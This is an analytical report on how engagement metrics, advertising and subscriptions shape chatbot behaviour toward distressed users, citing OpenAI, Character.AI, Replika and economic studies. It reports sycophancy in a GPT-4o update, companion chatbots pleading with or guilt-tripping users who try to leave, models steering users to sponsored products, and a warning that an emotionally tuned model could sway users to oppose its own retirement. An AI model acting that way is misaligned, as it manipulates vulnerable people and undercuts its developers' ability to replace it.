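It also gives mixed evidence on whether people like flattery. Users preferred HH in the test, but OpenAI's most vocal users complained within days of its release to everyone. This may be partly because a compliment that is pleasant once becomes suspicious when every reply contains one. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People's tastes also differ, as the later protests over the loss of GPT-4o showed.

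Besides user ratings, OpenAI used head-to-head comparisons to train GPT-4o, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users were therefore mostly choosing replies for qualities other than greater ability in those subjects, which could have included clearer writing as well as flattery.

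After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from March because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that version too sycophantic as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The cases cannot establish how many of these crises the chatbot caused, but a daily return rate would miss such crises, or even count them as successes while the person kept coming back.

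### OpenAI's usage targets

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success: "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." But the company also says that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that someone ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe for the long term. The policy is believable because it fits the incentives of a subscription business, but it offers limited reassurance about dependence, since a lonely person who needs ten minutes with the chatbot every night would score very well on return visits.

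Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer model was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman followed with a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo that put improving ChatGPT ahead of other work, including advertising. OpenAI was thus willing to postpone revenue to improve the product.

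A target of 5% more daily users is risky because it favors some proposals over others before anyone has discussed safety. An employee can cite the target to support a feature that raises daily use, but has to argue against it to propose that users take breaks. The target does not require anyone to make the chatbot clingier. Altman's memo asked for better speed, reliability and personalization, Newsday reported, and the first two should be good for nearly everyone. After the 981-person study that OpenAI ran with MIT, the company's safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025, after reports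 of severe effects on some users.

### Chatbots that ask for care

People may stay in a conversation because it comforts them or because they feel needed. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School separates these two motives using attachment theory, a psychological theory of how people bond with those who make them feel safe. People in distress seek comfort, but they also feel an urge to comfort others who seem distressed. A companion chatbot can appeal to both motives. If it has consoled someone for an hour and then writes that it will be lonely without them, leaving means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help.

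Both harms are probably greater for lonely people. Someone with children and friends can give and receive care elsewhere, but for a person with neither, the chatbot may be the only one who seems to need them. De Freitas expects older people who have lost relatives or pets to be especially vulnerable, along with adolescents, whose social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control. He also cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet.

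The idea that appeals for care keep people using a chatbot by this second route is still mostly theoretical, but De Freitas makes two predictions that could test it. If researchers first increase people's attachment to a chatbot, its appeals for care should keep them talking longer. Feelings of guilt or responsibility should also help explain why some users replace human company with a chatbot, even after accounting for the comfort they get from it.

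If people tend to answer a chatbot's plea to stay because ignoring it feels unkind, training on continued conversation would favor such pleas even if no one wrote them into the product. Under Chai's simplest labeling scheme, a user who answered "I'm sorry, I really have to sleep" would mark the plea as an engaging reply. Companion apps already make these pleas when users say goodbye, but their behavior alone does not show whether a developer wrote the pleas or training produced them.

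### Separating value from prolonging

Companies can reasonably reply that people talk longer and come back more because they are getting something they want. Irvine and colleagues assumed this from the start, and some of the evidence supports it. Chai increased retention more by reducing the replies users rejected than by training only to keep conversations going. Engagement with Meta's characters rose while their quality also improved. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and on a set of difficult Hindi conversations, failures to answer in the right language fell from 75% to 1.5%. For a distressed person, the value may be very large. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

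Conversation length doesn't show whether a chatbot is helping people or just keeping them talking. Neither does retention, because people who depend on the chatbot return as reliably as people who benefit from it. A company could use the A/B tests it already runs to find out whether people had meant to stop and whether the extra time helped. It would count the messages people send after saying they want to leave, and ask them the next day whether they were glad they had continued or wished they had stopped sooner. If a new version increased use and more people were glad, the increase would probably reflect real value. But if more people wished they had stopped, the new version would just be keeping them talking, even if users rated each reply highly.

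The next-day question would not be enough for distressed users, because someone who depends on a chatbot may sincerely be glad of every hour, and someone who has quit in disgust may not answer. The company would also need to follow both test groups for several months, including the people who left, and compare their sleep, time with other people and well-being. It would have to report the results for distressed users separately and recruit enough of them, since 150 people in each group would reveal only large effects. OpenAI and Meta have enough users to do this, but a solo developer with 400 users would need to rely on others' findings.

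Such a measure would change the chatbot's replies only if a bad result could stop a release. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment.

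## Advertising

A company that runs an ad-funded chatbot can gain from a distressed user in two ways. A longer conversation has room for more ads, and a more revealing one helps the company choose an ad that the person will click.

### How companies sell chatbot ads

OpenAI places ads below ChatGPT's replies and labels them as sponsored. Advertisers pay per thousand views or per click, and they compete in a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). In such an auction, an ad that suits the conversation can beat one with a higher bid, and the winner pays only what it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up.

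A simplified auction shows why users' disclosures are worth money to a platform. Suppose a hotel chain bids $4 a click, a mattress company bids $3, and a typical user has a 1% chance of clicking either ad. The hotel wins, pays $3 a click and brings the platform an average of 3 cents per view. Then the user mentions that she hasn't slept properly for weeks, which doubles her chance of clicking the mattress ad. The mattress company now wins, pays $2 a click and brings in 4 cents per view. Her remark raised the platform's average revenue per view by a third, even though the winning advertiser pays less per click.

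OpenAI can use a lot of personal information to judge an ad's relevance. Its help page lists the current conversation and, if the user has personalization turned on, past chats, ChatGPT's memory and earlier reactions to ads. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the company's EU privacy policy covers the time of day, location and type of device even for ads that are not personalized.

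Users may also reveal more than they would if they understood the arrangement. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites an experiment in which users made deeper disclosures on sensitive topics when a chatbot disclosed things about itself. It also notes that many users believe their chats are protected by laws such as HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, although those laws don't cover most chatbot platforms.

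A company can profit from a chat without showing ads in it. Meta uses text and voice conversations with its AI to target ads on its social media platforms, except for users in the UK, the EU and South Korea, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). The ads appear later, for example in an Instagram feed, so a rule against showing ads in sensitive chats would not prevent this targeting. Meta says that it excludes conversations on sensitive topics such as health and political views, but it is unclear whether a conversation about a breakup or loneliness would count.

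Smaller companies can now sell ads inside conversations too. According to research by the ad quality firm Deepsee.io, described in *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, which gives developers a reason to show ads to the rest. Kontext raised $10 million in 2025 to place ads in AI apps, and the ad network Taboola opened a similar service to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. The market for ads inside chats is still small. The research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to ads beside AI-generated content, such as search summaries, rather than inside chats.

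In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten warn that people who tell a chatbot about insomnia or anxiety might later see ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps, and that people who talk about body image might see ads for weight-loss programs. They note that Character.AI's privacy policy allows "tailored advertising". However, they base their argument on what such policies permit, and report no case of a company using a person's distress to choose an ad.

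### What economic models predict

Why do people spend so much time on content that seems to harm them? Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, answer with a model in which each user decides how much content, *q*, to consume. The benefit to the user is

*v = the largest possible value of u(q, h) − w(1 + a)q*

where *u* is the user's enjoyment, *h* is the share of content that is harmful, *a* is the amount of advertising per unit of content and *w* is the value of the user's time. A platform funded by ads earns

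*p(h) × a × Q − c(Q, h)*

where *p* is the price of an ad, *Q* is the total consumption of all users and *c* is the platform's cost. The price depends on *h* because advertisers may pay less to appear beside harmful content.

The central assumption is that harmful content can lower a person's total enjoyment while making the next minute harder to give up. Someone might wish they had never opened an angry comment thread but still want to see how the other side replies. Then *Q* can rise with *h* even though *v* falls, and the platform profits from harmful content until too many users leave or advertisers cut what they pay.

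Suppose harmful content increases a person's use from 20 to 22 hours a month but reduces what they would pay for the service from $10 to $8. If ads bring in 20 cents an hour, an ad-funded platform gains 40 cents a month from the harmful content. A subscription platform gains nothing from the extra hours and has to cut its price by $2 or lose the customer.

This advantage of subscriptions can disappear when there are network effects, where a service becomes more valuable to each user as other people use it more. Harmful content might keep other users active, which would raise what everyone is willing to pay. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that a subscription platform can then profit from harmful content if it has many users and they are not very sensitive to price. A private conversation with one companion has almost no network effects. Apps such as Character.AI,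 where people publish characters for others to talk to, probably have stronger ones.

The model is less reassuring about dependence because it treats harmful content as something that makes people less willing to pay. That is reasonable for insults in a news feed, but a chatbot that fosters dependence could harm someone while increasing what they would pay to keep it. For example, attachment to GPT-4o gave some users a reason to subscribe. Subscriptions therefore seem likely to discourage harms that customers notice and resent, but much less likely to discourage harms they experience as affection.

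The appendix also finds that an ad-funded platform may do best by showing some harmful content and publicly removing some of it, because users like to see rules enforced. A chatbot company could similarly display crisis hotlines and keep ads out of sensitive chats while its chatbot still pleads with people who try to leave. Those visible protections are therefore poor evidence that the chatbot lets people leave without pressure.

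*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) studies the harm that ads themselves can do. Its model fixes the time each user spends on the platform, so it cannot show whether ads lead platforms to prolong use. In the model, ads give users useful information about a product but sometimes make it look suitable when it isn't. Sophisticated users allow for this, while naive users underestimate it. Unless the naive users are almost as discerning as the others, a platform that must choose between ads and subscriptions will show so many ads that only naive users stay. These users buy too much and end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. Sophisticated users are also worse off, because the extra demand lets the seller raise the product's price.

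A platform that can offer several plans usually sells subscriptions to sophisticated users and shows heavy advertising to naive ones. Competition between platforms only partly protects naive users. ChatGPT's plans have a similar structure, with ads on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan but none on the more expensive ones. But many people probably choose the cheaper plans because they are short of money rather than because they misjudge ads.

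The model does not include distress, but distress could make users temporarily naive. A person who is desperate to sleep, for example, may be naive about a supplement sold as a sleep aid. In one extension of the model, naive users learn from disappointing purchases, which reduces the harm, but someone in a crisis may spend a lot before they learn.

### Evidence from social media

A field experiment reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, supports part of the first model. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Content counted as toxic if an algorithm predicted that at least two in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The experiment had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic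 Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), an account by one of the researchers.

People whose extension hid toxic posts spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. They also saw and clicked fewer ads. Across all three platforms, a combined measure of engagement fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts when its competitors don't may therefore lose users' time to them, which weakens its incentive to hide those posts.

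The evidence that toxic posts harmed the people who read them is weaker. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The experiment also measured how much money participants would want in exchange for reading similar posts again. Some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure, but the overall result was mixed.

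The experiment is good evidence that unpleasant content can increase ad revenue. It cannot show that subscriptions would remove the incentive, because all three platforms earned most of their money from ads. Applying the result to chatbots also takes some guesswork, because rude posts seem to hold attention by arousing curiosity, while a companion chatbot's plea to stay would work through guilt or affection.

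Other evidence suggests that ads bother most people very little. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a nine-year Facebook experiment in which the median cost of ads to users was less than 10% of the benefit they got from the platform. They argue that ads may do more harm by raising prices and leading people to make unwise purchases. The median is also a poor guide to the experience of a small group, such as people in crisis, who could fare much worse.

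### ChatGPT's ads since February 2026

In 2024, Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". OpenAI later projected that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads. The test began on February 9 with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

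When OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT, it barred them near sensitive or regulated topics, including health, mental health and politics. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, in April it stopped blocking them by default near medical, legal and financial advice but still kept them out of sensitive personal conversations. OpenAI still prohibited ads for legal services in August, but by November it allowed licensed American lawyers to advertise, including for immigration and personal injury cases.

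OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, bars ads from conversations that show "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT", including exclusive attachment and using ChatGPT in place of human support. It also bars ads when a specific person is in significant mental distress or is emotionally vulnerable because of grief, loneliness, a troubled relationship, coercion, unstable housing or serious financial hardship. A separate list of unsuitable subjects includes suicide and self-harm.

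The policy also currently bars ads for gambling, alcohol, dating apps and adult companion apps, and OpenAI rejects health products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". These rules are much closer to safe behavior than OpenAI's October 2025 standards for sensitive conversations, which did not address selling.

A distressed person can still see an ad. OpenAI considers whether a sensitive subject is central to the conversation, and a passing mention does not necessarily block ads. If someone writes that they have felt low since their mother died and then asks what to cook for one person, the system has to determine whether grief is central to the conversation.

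Dependence is even harder to recognize, because it often shows only over weeks of use. A person who talks to ChatGPT for four hours every night may never mention needing it. OpenAI already predicts which accounts belong to minors from when people are usually active and how they use ChatGPT over time, so it could probably look for dependence in a similar way.

The policy also covers only advertisers' messages. When free users who have turned off ads reach their lower message limit, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a paid plan, or more messages if they turn ads back on. A person who reaches the limit during a crisis could therefore see a sales offer, even in a chat that OpenAI keeps free of ads.

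### What the placement rules change for OpenAI

When the rules work, a message in a protected chat brings in no ad revenue. The Free and Go plans have no charge per message either, which leaves

*Marginal profit = − computing cost + (change in the chance that the customer stays × lifetime value) − expected cost of harm*

The revenue OpenAI gives up depends on how many ads the conversation would otherwise have carried, and estimates differ widely. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 replies for a marketing company and found ads in about 13%. Search Engine Journal reported that SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, found ads on 25.94% of 50,006 commercial prompts. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that an academic audit collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. That is about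 three ads per 100 replies if each conversation contained one reply, and fewer if conversations were longer.

The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 40 extra messages at 1 a.m., again assuming that ads bring in $20 per thousand views and that each reply costs $0.001 to compute. It leaves out retention and the cost of harm.

| Type of conversation | Share of replies with an ad | Ad revenue from 40 replies | Profit after computing cost |
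|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, at SE Ranking's rate for commercial prompts | 26% | $0.21 | +$0.17 |
| Unprotected, at Robinson's rate | 13% | $0.10 | +$0.06 |
| Unprotected, at the academic audit's rate | 3% | $0.02 | −$0.02 |
| Protected | 0% | $0 | −$0.04 |

The rules therefore cost OpenAI at most about 20 cents for the whole night, and perhaps only 2 cents. The lower figure may be more accurate, since people in distress are seldom shopping. OpenAI would also give up some of these ads even without the rules, because few advertisers want to appear beside a conversation about suicide.

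The rules do not affect the value of keeping a user, because someone who talks about loneliness on Monday without seeing an ad may ask for a recipe on Tuesday and see one for grocery delivery. OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether it could use Monday's conversation to choose Tuesday's ad when personalization is on. It promises that advertisers never receive users' chats or sensitive information about them.

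Ads currently bring in less from an average free user than that user's computing costs. If annual ad revenue per free user reached the $40 implied by OpenAI's projections for 2030, $35 would remain after computing costs at today's level. The 40 unpaid messages would then be worth their $0.04 cost if they raised the chance of the person staying for another year by about one in 900. The incentive OpenAI has kept could therefore become much larger than the one it has removed, which is small today.

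### Testing whether the rules work

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of whether ChatGPT keeps ads out of the conversations where OpenAI has promised not to show them. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts, but these were commercial queries, not personal conversations about health, so Search Engine Journal rightly warns against treating the figure as evidence that the safeguards failed.

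SE Ranking also found that 14.35% of ads were no more closely related to their own prompts than to randomly chosen ones. This suggests that OpenAI's ad matching is imprecise, but it is only weak evidence about the placement rules, since OpenAI may use a different system to recognize distress.

The academic audit, by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, used 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races to examine who sees ads. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive them. The odds ratio was 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so a $20,000 increase would reduce the odds of seeing an ad by about a third. The researchers could not determine the cause, which might be advertisers' targeting or the conversations themselves. They found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to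 settle the question.

Advertisers can do little to check whether the rules are being followed. ChatGPT matches ads to queries that OpenAI's own system writes, and Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers cannot see these queries. This is good for users' privacy, but it means a mattress company would not find out if its ad had appeared in a conversation about a husband's death.

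Researchers could test the rules with accounts like those in the audit. They would ask the same shopping question in an ordinary conversation, after a passing mention of grief, and after a long discussion of it. If none of 300 replies that the rules should keep ad-free contained an ad, the true rate of ads in such replies would very probably be below 1%. Ads would also need to appear in the ordinary conversations, to confirm that the accounts were eligible for them. The researchers could then keep asking ordinary questions from the same accounts to find out whether earlier disclosures influenced later ads. Such tests are worth doing because the parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens failed when outsiders tested them.

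### The argument over access

OpenAI argues that ads let it serve people who cannot pay. In its January announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), it promised that more people could use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Its rival Anthropic then ran a Super Bowl commercial for its chatbot Claude with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." According to eWeek's *The Ads Are Here*, Altman replied that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" and that OpenAI needed to reach billions of people who cannot afford subscriptions.

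Anthropic has also promised that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers and that Claude will not include unrequested product placements. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Search Engine Land reported that Gemini still had no ads by late March, but that Google had not ruled them out. Google already shows ads around the AI summaries in its search results. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has carried ads since August 2025.

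The access argument deserves weight because a distressed person with little money may have few other places to turn at night. The theoretical model by Ji and colleagues partly supports it, since ads can make it profitable to offer useful service to people whom a subscription-only company would not serve. But the model also predicts that ads leave people on ad-free and partly ad-funded plans worse off. Ads make it profitable for the company to worsen its middle plans, because customers then have a weaker alternative to the best plan and the company can charge more for it.

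So far, ads cover only about a fifth of the computing cost of an average free ChatGPT user, though OpenAI's ad business is less than a year old. Subscribers and investors presumably cover the rest.

dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post for the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, argues that ads bring in a second customer, "the one with the real money", and that developers will start to serve advertisers instead of users. This is not yet true of ChatGPT, where a Go subscriber pays $96 a year and the average free user brings in about $1 from ads. It is closer to the truth for Talkie, which earned most of its revenue from ads in the first nine months of 2025.

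One fear is that sponsors will influence the advice itself. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems and do not affect ChatGPT's answers, but a company could easily change this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently encouraged them to. In the paper's own tests, a short user request for a table of options prevented sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This is encouraging for people comparing flights, but someone who asks a chatbot how to get through the week is unlikely to make such a request.

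OpenAI also promises, "We don't optimize for time spent," but it can still pursue more daily users, who give it more chances to show ads.

### Laws on chatbot ads

Ji and colleagues report that in 2026 US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot ads to minors. The ban would not protect distressed adults, and it would probably change little at OpenAI, which already withholds ads from accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It could matter more for companion apps. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io examined 4,346 of them and found that 60% had app store ratings that made them accessible to minors.

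European law gives adults some control over how companies use their conversations. OpenAI's EU policy relies on users' consent for personalized ads, though the company is not initially offering these ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. For other ads, including those matched to the current chat, OpenAI claims a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. Gross and van Kolfschooten argue that none of the EU's data protection law, AI Act and Digital Services Act directly addresses the use of emotional disclosures in advertising. Consent may also do little to protect someone in a crisis, who is unlikely to study privacy settings before asking for help.

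A complete ban on chatbot ads could hurt consumers by removing money that pays for their service. For this reason, consumers as a group sometimes do best under a moderate limit on advertising in Ji and colleagues' model. But the model includes neither distressed users nor chatbots that prolong conversations, and the argument is much weaker against a ban covering only distressed users' conversations. This narrower ban would cost a company like OpenAI a few cents a night per person, and OpenAI has already adopted a version of it voluntarily. A law could extend the rule to companies that have not, and require them to let outsiders test it.

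## Subscriptions

A subscriber pays the same for ten messages a month as for ten thousand, so each extra message adds to the company's computing costs but not its revenue, by an amount that varies a lot between companies. ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan allows up to 1,280 messages a day, according to Michigan Public (2026). At Harvey's estimate of a third of a cent per answer, someone who used the whole allowance would cost OpenAI about $128 a month, and anyone who sent more than 200 messages a day would cost more than they paid. OpenAI therefore has some financial reason to want its heaviest users to send fewer messages.

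Character.AI's flat subscription fee gives it almost no reason to discourage a subscriber from talking all evening. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive told the bankruptcy court that the app had about 12 million monthly users, far fewer than the 20 million it had claimed, and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day. Computing cost the company about $7 million a month, or 58 cents per monthly user. If the average user opened the app on ten days a month, an hour of chatting cost about 3 cents, and a subscriber paying $9.99 would have to chat for more than 11 hours every day to use up the fee. The true threshold may be lower, because paying users get a longer memory, which makes each reply more expensive.

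Keeping a subscriber for another month is worth far more to the developer than saving a few cents on replies. An app store can increase this reward by taking a smaller commission on long-standing subscribers' payments. If it took 30% in the first year and 15% after that, the developer would receive $6.99 a month from a $9.99 plan in the first year and $8.49 a month in the second, or about $84 and $102 over each full year.

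Some subscribers keep paying because they have forgotten about the subscription, and others because leaving would hurt. Both groups bring in the same revenue, but they give a company different incentives when it designs a chatbot's behavior.

### Paying without using

The best-known evidence on forgetful customers comes from gyms. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) analyzed three years of records on 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who chose a monthly contract, which cost more than $70, went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. The average member who paid full price would have saved about $600 of the roughly $1,400 paid to the club.

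Gym members had expected to go more than twice as often as they did. On average, 2.31 months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, although canceling took only a trip to the club or a written note. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to quit at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. Monthly contracts continued until the member canceled, while annual contracts had to be renewed. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence best explains these findings, because people overestimate both how much they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel.

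Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, found similar inertia in ten large American subscription services by studying what happened when customers' payment cards expired or went missing. A replacement card usually has new details, which customers must enter to keep a subscription, so those who had forgotten about the service have to decide whether they want it. Harford (2023), describing an earlier version of the paper in *Netflix and bill*, reported that cancellations rose from 2% in a typical month to at least 8% in the month a card was replaced.

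Einav and colleagues estimated what this inertia is worth by assuming that a subscriber notices the subscription each month with probability *λ*, and cancels if the service is no longer worth its price. Their average estimate of *λ* was 0.18, which means someone who has stopped wanting a service takes about five and a half months (1/*λ*) on average to notice. Estimates for individual services ranged from 0.50, or two months, to 0.04, or more than two years. Inattention raised revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to more than 200% depending on the service.

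Some customers may notice the charge but find canceling a nuisance. When the researchers assumed this was the only reason for delay, they estimated an average revenue increase of 120%. They suspect that inattention matters more, but they cannot separate the two with their data. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average respondent spent over three times their first guess.

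These figures probably overstate what sellers gain, because the calculation assumes that the same people would have signed up anyway. In a newspaper experiment that Einav and colleagues cite, people were less likely to subscribe if the subscription renewed automatically, which suggests that some expected to forget to cancel. The figures may be even less accurate for chatbots. The payment data end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and PPC Land reports that AI apps lose subscribers about 30% faster than other apps.

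People who forget a subscription keep paying without using the chatbot, so the company profits without prolonging their conversations. It may even have a reason not to contact them, because an email like Seewa AI's "I miss you," which could win back a free user, could remind a paying one to cancel. Distressed people may be especially easy to profit from this way, since someone with severe depression might not check a card statement for months. The payment data can't show whether this happens because they contain nothing about customers' health.

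### Paying because leaving hurts

An attached subscriber is almost the opposite of a gym member who keeps paying but doesn't go. They use the service so much that they pay very little per hour, and if their card expired they would probably enter the new number that day. Researchers with access to a companion app's records could check whether light users drop out when their cards change and heavy users do not. If so, inattention would explain much of the revenue from light users but not from heavy users. The researchers would still have to ask the heavy users whether they had tried to stop, because people who simply enjoy an app also renew.

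Attachment also differs from the nuisance of canceling, which sometimes works against the company. In Einav and colleagues' second model, a customer who does nothing keeps the subscription in an ordinary month but loses it when their payment card changes. The pain of losing a companion always works in the company's favor, because a person feels it only if they leave.

Companies know that emotional closeness attracts subscribers. *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* (Ruchica S, 2026) reports that Replika's documentation for its Ultra plan offers "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection". But customers who have paid for a connection may resist any change to it, including one meant to make the product safer.

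### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The same month, Replika's developer, Luka, removed erotic roleplay from the app in Italy and elsewhere. Many subscribers had treated their companion as a romantic partner, and some felt that its personality had disappeared overnight. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted suicide prevention resources. In March, Luka restored the old behavior, but only for people who had joined before February 1.

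The subscribers' pressure worked partly against safety, because it brought back a feature unsuitable for any children on the app. Access depended on sign-up date, which is a poor substitute for an age check. But the feature's sudden removal had also hurt emotionally vulnerable people, whom the Italian authority wanted to protect. The compromise at least let people who already had a partner on the app keep it, while preventing new customers from forming the same kind of relationship.

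It also suited Luka commercially. The people who got their companions back were existing customers who could stop paying, while newcomers were not yet attached enough to protest.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI reversed itself much faster. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many paying customers asked for the model that the company changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In a statement quoted in Feedbagel's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other Older Models from ChatGPT*, OpenAI later said that some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed more time to adjust.

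Some of the protesters were plainly grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of comments in Japanese and English, includes one from a Japanese user who compared the model to a friend and had "cried all morning". Others had more practical complaints, such as weaker reasoning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of personal attachment to the model in 402 of 1,482 protest posts (27%). Only 6.3% of all posts combined such attachment with practical dependence. Many people had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

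People also objected to how OpenAI had treated them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified a much larger set of posts by theme. About 8,800 concerned the company's response and whether users could trust the company, slightly more than the 8,548 about people's experiences with the model. The posts are a poor sample of all subscribers, since people who didn't mind the change had little reason to write. Still, they suggest that more notice would have prevented some of the anger.

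In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that complaints about its earlier removal had shaped the personality of two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some users still protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time, OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

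The 0.1% figure understates the share of subscribers who chose GPT-4o, because free users could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, about 2% of subscribers were choosing it each day. These subscribers could delay the model's retirement by six months but not prevent it.

Pressure to restore GPT-4o probably worked against safety in August 2025. Altman had considered the model too sycophantic even after OpenAI withdrew the April update. Restoring it returned it to the people who had missed it most, some of whom were probably dependent on it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, a company cannot treat a strong protest as evidence that the model was good for the protesters.

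But a company could misuse this argument to dismiss any complaint as a symptom of dependence, including useful ones such as those about the flattering update of April 2025. People who had lost a working tool understood their own interests, and the extra six months gave attached users time to get used to a successor. The effect on safety also depends on what OpenAI learned from the complaints. A warmer style could comfort lonely people without flattering them, or it could lead users to become attached to the new model as they had to the old one. Posts written during the protests are not enough to determine the effect, so researchers would need to follow people for months after they lost GPT-4o and compare them with similar people who had kept it.

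### How free tiers find subscribers

Companion apps often let people form a habit before asking them to pay. Anyone can chat on Character.AI for free, and its paid plan, c.ai+, mostly removes annoyances that the heaviest users notice most, according to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*. Replika asks for money before most users have formed a habit. Sacra estimates that it had about 2 million monthly users in early 2024, a tenth as many as Character.AI, but earned $24 million to $30 million a year. That is at least $2 million a month, compared with about $0.6 million from Character.AI's subscriptions in January 2024.

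Subscribers to c.ai+ see no ads, avoid a "slow mode" and get unlimited voice calls and better memory, according to CostBench's *Character.ai Free Plan 2026*. Memory matters most to users who are attached to a character. Someone who has told a character about their mother's death may pay $9.99 a month to avoid having to repeat it.

Character.AI made its free version less convenient in 2026 as it ran short of money. According to eesel AI's *Character AI pricing in 2026* (2026), full-screen ads began interrupting chats in February, and in March the company announced limits on several free features, such as "swipes", which let users ask for a different reply. One Reddit user accepted the need for ads but was appalled by "limits on CHATTING".

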